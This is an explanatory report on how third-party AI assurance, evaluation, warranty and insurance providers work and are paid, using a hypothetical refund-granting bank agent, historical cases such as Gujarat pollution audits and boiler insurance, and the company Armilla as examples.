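# Business models of third-party AI assurance and evaluation providers

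## How AI testing, guarantees and insurance work, and who pays for each

An AI assurance provider is an independent firm that assesses another company's AI system and reports the result to others. Buyers want these reports because they can place little trust in a seller's account of its own product. The industry is young. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market, with about £1 billion of gross value added in 2024. Independent assessors made up only a small part of that market.

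Most assurance providers sell only an opinion. Some also promise to pay if the system fails, or arrange for an insurer to do so. A hypothetical example helps distinguish these products. A start-up sells a bank a customer-service agent, which is software built on an AI model that can answer questions and act in the bank's systems. The start-up rents the model from a larger AI company. One month, the agent begins refunding overdraft fees to customers who do not qualify. It makes 15,000 refunds of $40 each before anyone at the bank notices, costing the bank $600,000.

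### What testing can tell the bank

Evaluation means testing what a system does. Before the sale, a tester might have staged 2,000 conversations in which an ineligible customer asks for a refund, some politely and some with a made-up story, and counted how often the agent gave in. Ten failures would be a rate of 0.5%. That figure holds only for those conversations and that version of the agent. If a customer finds a phrase that works and posts it online, the real rate could be much higher.

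Testing is one of several techniques used in assurance, which the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a guide from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), describes as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system meets relevant criteria. These can be laws, technical standards or an organisation's own values. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) borrows a distinction from accounting, in which an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance also examines the process that produced them and can do so at any stage. In the paper's method, assessors interview the people who commissioned, built and use the system, then score it against a rubric of good practice. At the bank, such an assessor would ask who let the agent issue refunds without a human's approval, whether anyone watches the daily total, and whether the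 start-up repeats its tests when the model's supplier releases an update. Those questions bear directly on the $600,000, because an agent with a poor error rate does little harm if someone stops it on the first afternoon.

A certificate reduces all this to a statement that requirements were met. ISO, the international standards body, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements, so the bank should first ask which requirements. One standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's AI management system, including its policies, responsibilities and reviews. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, is developing a scheme for checking the bodies that issue certificates against it. IAF and ISO caution that the requirements of ISO 9001, an older management standard for quality, are for an organisation's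 management system, "not for its products". The same reasoning applies to ISO/IEC 42001, so the start-up could hold a valid certificate and still ship an agent that gives money away. Even a certificate for the agent itself would describe the agent only as it was on the day of the assessment.

The start-up usually pays for all of this because it wants the sale, though a large buyer sometimes commissions its own tests. An independent assessor therefore often depends on the firm it is assessing for both its fee and its information. The UK government noted that firms may withhold information because they worry about commercial confidentiality or do not see the risks in their own systems. None of these documents by itself entitles the bank to any of its $600,000.

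### Who promises to pay the bank, and when

In its contract with the bank, the start-up probably promises that the agent will follow the bank's refund rules. If the agent breaks them, the start-up owes the bank damages. To collect, the bank has to show the breach and the loss, in court if necessary, and the start-up has to have the money to pay. The contract probably also caps the damages, since software suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the bank pays $120,000 a year for the agent, a cap at that level leaves it $480,000 short.

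A performance warranty avoids much of that argument by setting a measurable target in advance. The start-up might promise that the agent will grant no more than 1% of refund requests from ineligible customers, measured each quarter by an agreed method, and that it will return the year's fee to the bank if the rate is higher. The missed target triggers the payment, so the bank need not prove negligence and, depending on the wording, need not prove any loss. An insurer can reimburse the start-up for what it pays out. The weakness is that the measure and the sum are fixed beforehand. If the agent makes few mistakes but makes them on the largest refunds, the rate stays under 1% and the bank gets nothing under the warranty.

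With liability insurance, the start-up pays an insurer a premium, and the policy is triggered when somebody else, here the bank, makes a claim against the start-up. The insurer pays the start-up's lawyers and then whatever the start-up turns out to owe, up to the policy's limit. The money may end up with the bank, but the bank is not a party to the policy. It normally has to win or settle against the start-up first, and the insurer can refuse to pay for reasons unrelated to the bank, such as a late report of the claim or a misleading answer on the application form. The insurance also doesn't increase what the start-up owes. If the contract caps the start-up's liability at $120,000, the cap also limits what the insurer pays toward that liability.

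The bank's own liability insurance would not cover the refunds, because the bank has lost its own money and nobody is suing it. That changes if the agent promises a customer a refund and the bank then refuses to pay it. Insure Your Agent's *Does my business insurance cover AI errors?* describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for what its chatbot had told a customer and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

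### From the customer to the reinsurer

If the start-up decides to buy liability insurance for $50,000 a year, it goes to a broker, who acts for the customer and looks for an insurer willing to take the risk. For an unusual risk, the broker often goes to a managing general agent (MGA), a firm that prices and issues policies on an insurer's behalf. At Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates take on risks, a firm with this authority is called a coverholder. Some firms that assess AI systems have become MGAs or coverholders, partly because their test results help them set the price. The insurer's capital backs the policy, and a reinsurer usually insures the insurer.

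The broker, the managing general agent (MGA), the insurer and the reinsurer each take a share of the premium. They negotiate the actual percentages and seldom publish them, so the ones here are only illustrative. On a $50,000 premium, the broker keeps 15%, or $7,500, and the MGA keeps the same amount. The insurer receives the remaining $35,000 and passes $17,500 of it to the reinsurer under an agreement to share the business equally.

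Claims money flows the other way, starting with the insurer, which owes the start-up the whole claim. The insurer then recovers half from the reinsurer, but it still owes the full amount if the reinsurer cannot pay. The broker and the MGA normally owe nothing, even if the MGA designed the policy, set its price and handles the claim. The start-up therefore needs to check which insurer is named on the policy, whatever brand appears on the website. An MGA often earns an extra commission in years with few claims, which gives it some stake in choosing customers well, but in a bad year it loses income and reputation, while the insurer loses capital.

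How much the insurer pays depends on four terms. In this example, the start-up's policy has a limit of $1 million per claim, an aggregate limit of $1.5 million for all claims in the year, and a retention of $100,000, the first part of each loss, which the start-up pays itself. The bank has also negotiated the contractual cap up to $2 million, so the start-up owes the full $600,000.

- On the bank's claim, the start-up pays $100,000 and the insurer $500,000.
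- Later that year a retailer using the same agent brings a claim for $1.3 million. The start-up pays its $100,000 retention. Of the remaining $1.2 million, the insurer pays $1 million, the limit for one claim, and the start-up has to find the other $200,000.
- The insurer has now paid $1.5 million and the aggregate limit is used up. A third claim would fall entirely on the start-up.

In many policies the lawyers' bills count towards the limit as well, so a long dispute shrinks what is left for the claimant.

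The fourth term, the loss ratio, is total claims divided by total premiums across all the insurer's policies over the same period. If 100 start-ups each pay $50,000, premiums come to $5 million. If the insurer pays $1.5 million for this start-up and another $1.5 million for the rest, the loss ratio is 60%. Commissions take another 30% of premiums, which leaves ten cents of each premium dollar for the insurer's own costs and profit. This result depends on most of the 100 start-ups having few or no claims that year. If ten of them built on the same underlying model, and one fault in it exhausted all ten policies, claims would reach at least $15 million and the loss ratio at least 300%.

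### Silent cover and the AI exclusions

Until recently, few companies bought insurance specifically for AI. Policies written for other purposes covered AI losses because their wording didn't exclude them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The term echoes "silent cyber" from some twenty years ago, when insurers realised that ordinary property and liability policies were covering hacking losses they hadn't charged for. Insurers wrote exclusions for those losses, then built a large business selling separate cyber policies.

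Two kinds of insurance policy matter most for AI errors. Commercial general liability, the basic policy for American businesses, covers claims for bodily injury, property damage, and a group of wrongs called personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers claims that faulty professional work or technology cost a client money. The bank's claim against the start-up falls under E&O.

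Insurers are ending their policies' silence on AI more because of the losses they fear than the claims they have paid. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one, in a field with little loss history to price from. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, describing "very limited claim activity to date" in October 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a count by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But most of these suits have concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors, which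 are quite different from an agent mishandling refunds.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO, unrelated to the standards body), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability policies are based on. In January 2026, ISO made three optional exclusions for generative AI available to insurers. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, had already written its own, much broader exclusion.

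| Exclusion | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, and nothing else |
| CG 35 08 | Products/completed operations liability, for harm from goods after sale or work after completion | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
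| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', E&O and fiduciary liability | Any claim arising out of anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, and claims over statements about AI, breaches of AI law, or demands to investigate AI risks |

PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprinted all three standard forms, each of which contains little more than the exclusion and a definition of generative AI. The definition covers any machine-learning model that can produce "content or responses". A vision system that only passes or rejects parts creates no content in the usual sense, but a court may have to decide whether a rejection is a "response".

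These three forms don't change the bank's coverage for wrongly granted refunds. Such a refund injures nobody, damages no property and defames no one, so a general liability policy would not have paid for it in 2025 either. The forms would matter if the agent told one customer that another was a fraudster, because that could be defamation.

National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, an analysis by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, prints the full text of Berkley's exclusion. The exclusion applies to any product or service the insured sells "incorporating Artificial Intelligence", which describes the start-up's whole business, and to any promise allegedly made by "a chatbot or virtual customer service agent". Its definition of AI is almost word for word the one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, wrote for general policy use, which Kim and colleagues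 quote in their paper. That definition is broad, so an exclusion that uses it excludes a great deal. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a law-firm commentary written for policyholders, notes that, read literally, the definition could include machine assistance that companies had used for years before generative AI.

It is not yet clear whether courts will read the exclusion literally. Policyholder Pulse points out that American courts construe exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, that an insurer must generally defend a whole lawsuit if any part of it might fall within the policy, and that judges resist exclusions that would eliminate the cover the customer paid for. A start-up that sells only AI could use that last argument. These are policyholders' arguments, and in July 2026 a lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Insurance Journal that no leading case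 had yet tested the AI exclusions.

The number of policies that carry the exclusions is also less clear than some headlines suggest. American insurers generally file new wording with state regulators before using it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed the standard forms or their own equivalents by April. But a filing only permits an insurer to use a form, and does not show that the insurer has attached it to any policy. A Verisk executive who helped write the exclusions told Insurance Journal that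 he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

The start-up's protection lies in E&O policies, which have no single standard form. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's survey of the market, finds that some insurers decline to cover AI outputs under technology E&O, while others add wording that expressly covers a defined list of AI failures. Cyber policies have changed less. Some insurers have added wording to confirm that they cover deepfake fraud and AI-driven cyberattacks, but these policies were not designed to cover liability for an AI system's outputs. Fenwick is most concerned about gaps between policies. Each insurer narrows its own policy without regard to the others, so the same event can fall under one policy, another or none, depending on how the claimant's lawyers describe it.

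Companies can buy separate AI policies to fill gaps in their existing cover, though not all of these policies fill the same gap. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, relaying reporting by The Information, puts their limits at between $2 million and $50 million and their annual premiums at between a few hundred dollars and several hundred thousand. Testudo, a specialist that planned to launch as a Lloyd's coverholder at the end of 2025, designed its policy for companies that use other firms' generative AI, and included financial loss that AI errors cause to third parties, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A business in the bank's position could buy this policy to cover claims from its customers, but the start-up could not, because Testudo had decided to exclude AI vendors for the time being,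 reasoning that technology E&O policies already covered them.

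## Why a testing firm would also guarantee or insure what it tests

A start-up that pays for a test of its own agent wants a good result, and testers know that if they are strict, it can hire someone else next year. If a lenient report turns out to be wrong, the loss falls on the customer that relied on it, such as a bank. In the bond market, this arrangement is called "issuer pays", and it is the usual one wherever private firms check other private firms. Some AI evaluators try to avoid it by relying on donations. Others offer a commercial remedy by backing their results with their own money.

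### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest measurement of how much the arrangement distorts reports comes from Indian factories. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm, which the plant chooses and pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported. As safeguards, the state limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred audit firms from keeping a client for more than three years running, and could revoke an auditor's licence for a false report.

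Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010. These plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. Engineering colleges, which never competed for these clients, repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges', from 35,000 rupees an audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

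| | Ordinary rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Share of airborne-particle readings that auditors put just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Share that the colleges found there | 19% | 14% |

At the plants under ordinary rules, auditors reported 7% of particle readings as over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Across all pollutants, auditors there falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut these false reports by roughly four-fifths. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

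Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Nearly all of the drop came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is because the regulator rarely punished smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant was less than 1.5 times over, so an honest audit was a serious threat only to the worst polluters. The average also depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the drop to 0.11 standard deviations.

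The auditors in the Gujarat trial did not sell insurance. The reform changed who chose the auditor, who paid, who rechecked the work and how auditors were rewarded for accuracy, all at once, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these changes. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. But Duflo and colleagues also argue that rechecks would have achieved little if plants had still chosen their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still have won work.

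That is awkward for a firm that both tests and insures AI systems. Insurance gives it a financial reason to be accurate, with claims replacing the colleges' rechecks, but the client still chooses and pays the firm. Claims are also a slower and less complete check than a chemist's recheck ten days later, because they come months or years after the test, and only when something has gone wrong and someone has asked for money.

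### Credit ratings before 2008

A company or bank that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that grades the bond's risk of default. Before 2008, banks that packaged home loans into securities could show a deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

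Bad forecasting alone could have produced that figure, but Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to the agencies' incentives. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing securities made more accurate judgments than the team handling new business, and that the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) found that an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Concern for reputation did not restrain the rating agencies enough, though it should have restrained them more than it did Gujarat's many small auditors, since three large firms dominated the ratings market.

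Having to pay for defaults would not necessarily have prevented the rating agencies' mistake. Bond insurers such as Ambac and MBIA examined mortgage securities and guaranteed the payments on them, and they made much the same mistake. Both lost their own top ratings in 2008, and Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Having money at stake removes a tester's reward for leniency but doesn't improve its understanding of the risk, and a single misunderstanding can affect everything it has guaranteed.

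### The argument for combining them, step by step

The argument for combining testing with insurance has several steps, and each depends on conditions that may not hold. AIUC, a start-up that sells an audit and insurance together, has built its business on a version of this argument.

A guarantee can signal quality. Suppose a start-up promises to refund a bank's $120,000 annual fee if its agent misses a target. A start-up with a good agent has a 2% chance of paying, and one with a bad agent has a 20% chance, so the promise costs them an average of $2,400 and $24,000 a year respectively. If the promise brings in $10,000 of extra profit, only the start-up with the good agent gains by making it. The bank can therefore treat the offer as evidence of quality even if it cannot judge the agent itself. This works only if start-ups know roughly how good their agents are, have the money to pay, and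 bear the cost themselves. If an insurer reimburses both start-ups and charges them the same premium, the promise costs both the same and no longer signals quality. To preserve the signal, the insurer has to tell the good agent from the bad one and set premiums accordingly.

Testing can also help insurers with adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to want insurance most. Suppose 80 careful start-ups each expect losses of $20,000 a year and 20 careless ones each expect $120,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge each at least the average, $40,000. Many careful start-ups will find this too expensive and leave, which raises the average for the rest and drives out more careful ones. If a $10,000 test can identify the careful start-ups, the insurer can cover them for $30,000, including the cost of the test. For this to work, the test has to predict claims,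 which is harder than finding faults, and it has to cost less than the overcharge it removes. It also has to be unprofitable for rival insurers to skip the test and cover the careless start-ups.

Once a start-up has insurance, it has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a daily check on the agent's refunds costs $15,000 a year and prevents $30,000 of expected losses. An uninsured start-up would pay for the check, but an insured one might save only $10,000 from it, the share of those losses that falls within its retention, and drop it. The insurer can make the check a condition of the policy, or offer a discount of between $5,000 and $20,000 for it, and both sides are better off. But the insurer has to know that the start-up is still doing the check in month nine, which a test before the policy starts cannot show.

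Car insurance offers some evidence that continuous monitoring can help with both problems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an American study in which drivers could let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and those who volunteered became 30% safer once monitored. Trout is a researcher at AIUC, which did not fund the review.

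Claims could then improve the tests, because a tester that sees which systems led to losses can drop the questions that didn't predict them. *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* (Recamara) describes a similar analysis by the broker Marsh, which compared 12 security measures with its clients' cyber claims. Marsh found that companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Those companies may well be more careful in other ways, so the rehearsals may not explain the whole difference. An AI tester would need access to the insurer's claims files, enough claims to show a pattern, and systems that change slowly enough for last year's pattern to hold.

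The last benefit is convenience. The bank's security, legal and purchasing teams might each want to review the start-up's agent, as would every other customer. If they all accept one report with insurance attached, the start-up saves months and can pay for the report with the money it saves. But if the bank's teams treat the insurance as proof of safety and skip their own checks, they may miss problems that the policy doesn't cover.

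All of these steps assume that whoever runs the test loses money when the test is wrong. That is true of an insurer that does its own testing, but normally not of a testing firm that works as a managing general agent (MGA). In the earlier example with a $50,000 premium, an insurer that received its $35,000 share and covered an applicant with expected claims of $120,000 would lose $85,000 on average, while the MGA would still earn its $7,500. A profit commission helps, because if the MGA also receives 20% of the insurer's profit on all its policies, accepting this applicant reduces that commission by $17,000, and the MGA should decline. But in a year that is already heading for a loss, the MGA would receive no profit commission anyway, so it again has a reason to accept the applicant and earn the $7,500.

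A firm that both tests a system and pays when it fails also has a new temptation to decide that its guarantee didn't cover that kind of failure.

### Boilers, wiring and fuel tanks

In April 1865, boilers exploded on the Sultana, a Mississippi steamboat, killing more than 1,100 people. The next year a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which is still in business. Its engineers inspect a boiler, tell the owner what to repair, insure it once they are satisfied, and come back to check. If they miss a crack and the boiler explodes, the company pays for the damage. Inspections use a large part of the premium, and customers value them for their own sake, partly because many American states require boiler inspections and accept those done by insurers. AIG, a large American insurer, bought the company for about $1.2 billion in 2000 and sold it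 to the German reinsurer Munich Re for $742 million in 2009, after the government had rescued AIG.

Boiler explosions became much rarer in the United States during the twentieth century, but it is hard to say how much insurers contributed. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote rules for boilers, and engineers published a national code ten years later. Steel also improved, and many factories stopped making their own steam and bought electricity instead. Nobody randomly assigned boilers to insurers, so there is no equivalent of the Gujarat trial.

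Underground fuel tanks offer a fairer comparison. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, in a 2011 study that Trout cites, found that leaks fell by more than 20% after an American state closed the public fund that had paid for cleaning them up and owners had to buy private insurance priced by risk. The study compares private insurance with a public fund that gave owners little reason to replace old tanks, so it does not show that insured owners took more care than they would have with no cover at all.

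Underwriters Laboratories (UL) developed alongside the insurance business without selling insurance itself. In 1893, insurers sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to examine the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year he opened a testing laboratory with fire insurers' money. UL tests products against published standards, lets manufacturers put its mark on those that pass, and sends inspectors to their factories unannounced. Its commercial arm, UL Solutions, listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024 and had revenue of about $2.9 billion that year. Manufacturers pay for the tests, as Gujarat's plants did, and UL does not promise to compensate the public if a certified product causes a fire.

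The bundling argument implies that UL should be too lenient. Fire insurers probably protected it from this, especially in its early decades, because they paid for fire damage, helped to finance the laboratory and had good reason to notice if its mark became unreliable. Local inspectors and large retailers later relied on the mark too. A manufacturer had little to gain from finding a more lenient laboratory if its customers and their insurers would not accept the result. So the tester may not need to bear the loss itself, provided that someone who does bear it has a say over which tests are accepted. As with boilers, there is no reliable estimate of how many fires UL prevented, because building codes, fire brigades and household wiring all improved over the same period.

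### What cyber insurance did for security

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to speed the growth of cyber insurance. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) recounts that officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and offer discounts to companies that installed them. Insurers could also revise their requirements at each annual renewal, while new regulations could take years to pass. AI insurers now hope for much the same thing.

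The early results were poor. *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, a 2019 review by Woods and Moore, combined interviews with nine underwriters (the people who decide whether to insure a customer and at what price) at Lloyd's of London with other researchers' studies of policies, application forms and claims. Insurers did ask about security, but the forms collected only basic information about a company's technology. For larger clients, underwriters often skipped the form and questioned the company in a group phone call, where some questions went unanswered. Security had no effect on the price in 45% of the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American regulators. Policies seldom required customers to maintain their defences. One insurer refused to pay a hospital group that had left factory settings and obsolete software in place after saying otherwise on its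 application. This was the first case of its kind, and many in the industry thought the customer should have negotiated away the terms that allowed the refusal.

Competition was a large part of the reason. Brokers sent customers to whichever insurer asked the fewest questions, and since brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, they earned more by negotiating broader cover than a cheaper policy with strict conditions. Discounts also had little effect, because most security measures cost far more than they saved in premiums. Woods and Moore compare discounts for already secure customers to a cinema's student tickets, which nobody expects to increase university enrollment. They add that a sensible company would already have bought any protection that paid for itself, since it bears many losses that its insurer does not cover.

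Insurers did better after an attack, when they could quickly supply lawyers and technical specialists and see that this made claims smaller. But the lawyers sometimes made future attacks harder to prevent. Schwarcz and Wolff have found that some stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case a plaintiff used them as evidence of negligence. This lowered the risk of losing a lawsuit, but it also kept the company from learning how the attackers got in.

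A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and changed the market. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that customers and brokers had favoured the insurers with the lowest standards and prices for two decades, and that the ransomware losses created an opportunity for insurers that could judge risk and push customers to improve their security. Insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with making it standard. In a 2025 University of California, Berkeley study of healthcare organisations, 80% of respondents had added security controls, staff or audits specifically to qualify for insurance, according to FIR Risk Advisory's *When Insurance Becomes a Security Tool* (2025).

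These are signs that insurers changed what companies did, but they are weaker evidence that companies suffered fewer attacks. The Berkeley figure is self-reported, and a purchase made to satisfy an insurer may not be the one that would have helped most. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance-industry body, says that cyber insurers influence their customers' security. It cites a study in which 92% of reported losses that might have qualified for cover did qualify, which is reassuring about whether policies cover claims but doesn't measure prevention. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) found, however, that most policies encouraged companies to manage the consequences of a breach more than to prevent one.

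Schwarcz and Wolff are more pessimistic. They say most insurers still set prices mainly by a customer's revenue and industry, and that a questionnaire can show whether a company encrypts its data but not how well. They expect AI insurers to do the same, because assessing an AI system takes expertise that most insurers lack and money that insurers competing for customers in a growing market would rather not spend. They make an exception for narrow performance guarantees, which a few insurers have sold for years. These guarantees cover measurable tasks with a track record that insurers can use to set prices, but Schwarcz and Wolff think they do little about the broader dangers that people hope insurance will reduce.

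### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Schwarcz had made a more general case against relying on insurers in a 2022 article with Kenneth Abraham, another insurance scholar. They accept that insurers try to control moral hazard, but argue that insurance creates this hazard, so partly reducing it does not make the world safer than it would be without insurance. An insurer that goes further and pays to make a start-up's agent safer may not keep the benefit, because a competitor that spent nothing on the improvements can insure the start-up at a lower price the next year.

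Avraham and Porat (2023) go further in *The Dark Side of Insurance*. They argue that although each insurer wants fewer claims from its current customers, insurers as a group have a long-term interest in risk, because without it nobody would buy insurance. Other scholars dispute this. Even if it is true, an insurer still gains from every accident it prevents while a policy is in force.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that the benefits are not automatic but replies that they draw too bleak a lesson from cyber insurance. Insurers now scan many customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual form. Simulated attacks on AI systems are also cheap to run, so an insurer can learn about the risks without waiting years for claims. Trout worries more about how fast AI changes than about the lack of past claims.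 He also thinks even crude pricing can do some good. Premiums that rise with the scale of a company's AI deployment give it a reason to be cautious about expanding, although they don't reward it for making each system safer.

He also points to older successes. After American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices were also changing, so the insurers deserve only part of the credit. Nuclear power is a closer match for the testing firms' plans. American Nuclear Insurers, which insures only nuclear risks, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and uses the results to set premiums. By the 1970s nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right,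 while a government report had put it at once in 20,000. Serious incidents have since fallen more than tenfold. However, government inspectors were visiting the same plants throughout, and American Nuclear Insurers had no competitor for part of its compulsory cover, so it did not have to worry about a rival insuring the plants it had made safer.

Trout's 2025 review gives less reason to expect insurance to make products like the bank's customer-service agent safer. It finds that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm in catastrophes that affect outsiders, and much less in small losses and in accidents involving a product's own buyers, because a company that sells a faulty product already risks losing its customers. The exception is when buyers cannot tell a good product from a bad one, which is the problem AI testing firms say they solve.

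Another obstacle is that AI policies are small. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, and the separate AI policies on sale have much lower limits. But even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can be good at preventing losses, and a specialist with cheap automated tests might find it worthwhile to examine a customer whose premium a general insurer would set from an application form.

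## Armilla: from testing to warranties to liability insurance

Armilla, a Toronto company founded in 2020, began by testing other firms' AI models and now sells insurance against their failures. It added a warranty in 2023 and a liability policy in April 2025. At each step, more money depended on its judgment of a model, and most of that money belonged to larger insurers.

### The testing business

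Armilla spent its first years measuring whether models were accurate, fair to different groups of people, and robust to unfamiliar inputs. Karthik Ramakrishnan, its chief executive, called robustness the most important of these in an interview that Armilla (2024) republished. Armilla tests robustness by giving a model data unlike anything in its training, such as handwritten invoices for a model that has only seen typed ones. A good model flags what it cannot read, while a riskier one, according to Ramakrishnan, behaves erratically.

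Vendors bought these assessments to help sell their products. Vendors that passed could display an Armilla Verified badge. According to Armilla's *Solutions for AI assessment & risk transfer*, they also received a private report on what to fix and a public one to show customers. Some companies that use AI bought tests too, including the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, which wanted to check its own customer-support tool.

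Armilla's income at this stage depended on selling individual assessments. By January 2026 it had completed more than 500. At the $10,000 to $20,000 it charged in 2024, 500 assessments would bring in $5 million to $10 million over about five years, though Armilla has not said how many it did at that price. That would be modest revenue for a company with 13 full-time employees in early 2024, according to BetaKit's *Y Combinator and Yoshua Bengio-backed Armilla AI secures $6 million CAD*. By then Armilla had raised $7 million from investors, including two insurance companies, Greenlight Re and Chaucer, that also backed its next product.

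Armilla designed that product in 2023 at Lloyd's Lab, a ten-week programme for new insurance ideas. An early version of Lloyd's profile of the firm, *Armilla AI*, still described a business of evaluations, audits and guarantees, and listed its status as "MGA (planned)".

### How the warranty works

On 28 September 2023, Armilla (2023) announced Armilla Guaranteed, a warranty on AI products that had passed its assessment. The first step is to agree on how to measure the product's performance. One early customer, BUDDI AI, makes software that turns patient records into billing codes. It promised hospitals that the software would automatically code more than 70% of charts each month, at 95% accuracy. The promise needs both numbers because the software could meet an accuracy target alone by coding only the easy charts and leaving the rest to the hospital's staff.

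Armilla then tests the model against the agreed measure. In 2023 it said its software could complete an assessment, including a qualitative review, in a few hours. If the model passes, the customer can get a warranty that it will keep performing that well.

The public document closest to a contract is the *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) from One80 Intermediaries, a Boston insurance broker that distributed the warranty. It summarizes the terms, which are subject to change.

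| Term | Sample of June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Who holds the warranty | The company that buys the AI model |
| Length | One year, renewable |
| Trigger | The model misses the performance or fairness measures in Armilla's assessment |
| Most it pays | One year's cost of the model |
| Deductible | None |
| Price | 3% to 5% of the model's subscription |
| Assessment fee | $10,000 to $20,000, charged once even if several customers buy the same model |

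A buyer that finds the model falling short must first tell the vendor and give it time to fix the problem, with the deadline set in an appendix to each contract. If the model still falls short after that, the buyer files a claim with Armilla. A buyer whose vendor fixes the problem in time presumably gets nothing for the period when the model fell short.

The remedy is a refund of the licence fee. VentureBeat reported at the launch that the money would come through the reinsurers Swiss Re and Greenlight Re and the specialty insurer Chaucer. Greenlight Re took part through a Lloyd's syndicate. Armilla's announcement did not give each company's share of losses. The sample sheet does not name an insurer, so a buyer would have to ask who owed it the refund. Swiss Re's present role is also unclear. Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* lists it as a backer, but Armilla's *Protecting AI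 Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* lists only Chaucer and Greenlight Re.

A warranty that refunds the fee offers much less protection than one that compensates for damage. Ramakrishnan told BetaKit that Armilla's warranty would have covered the Air Canada chatbot's error. Under the terms described in the same article, the airline could have recovered at most what it had paid for the chatbot, and the customer would have received nothing. Even the refund would have required the chatbot to miss an agreed performance measure, which one bad answer would be unlikely to cause.

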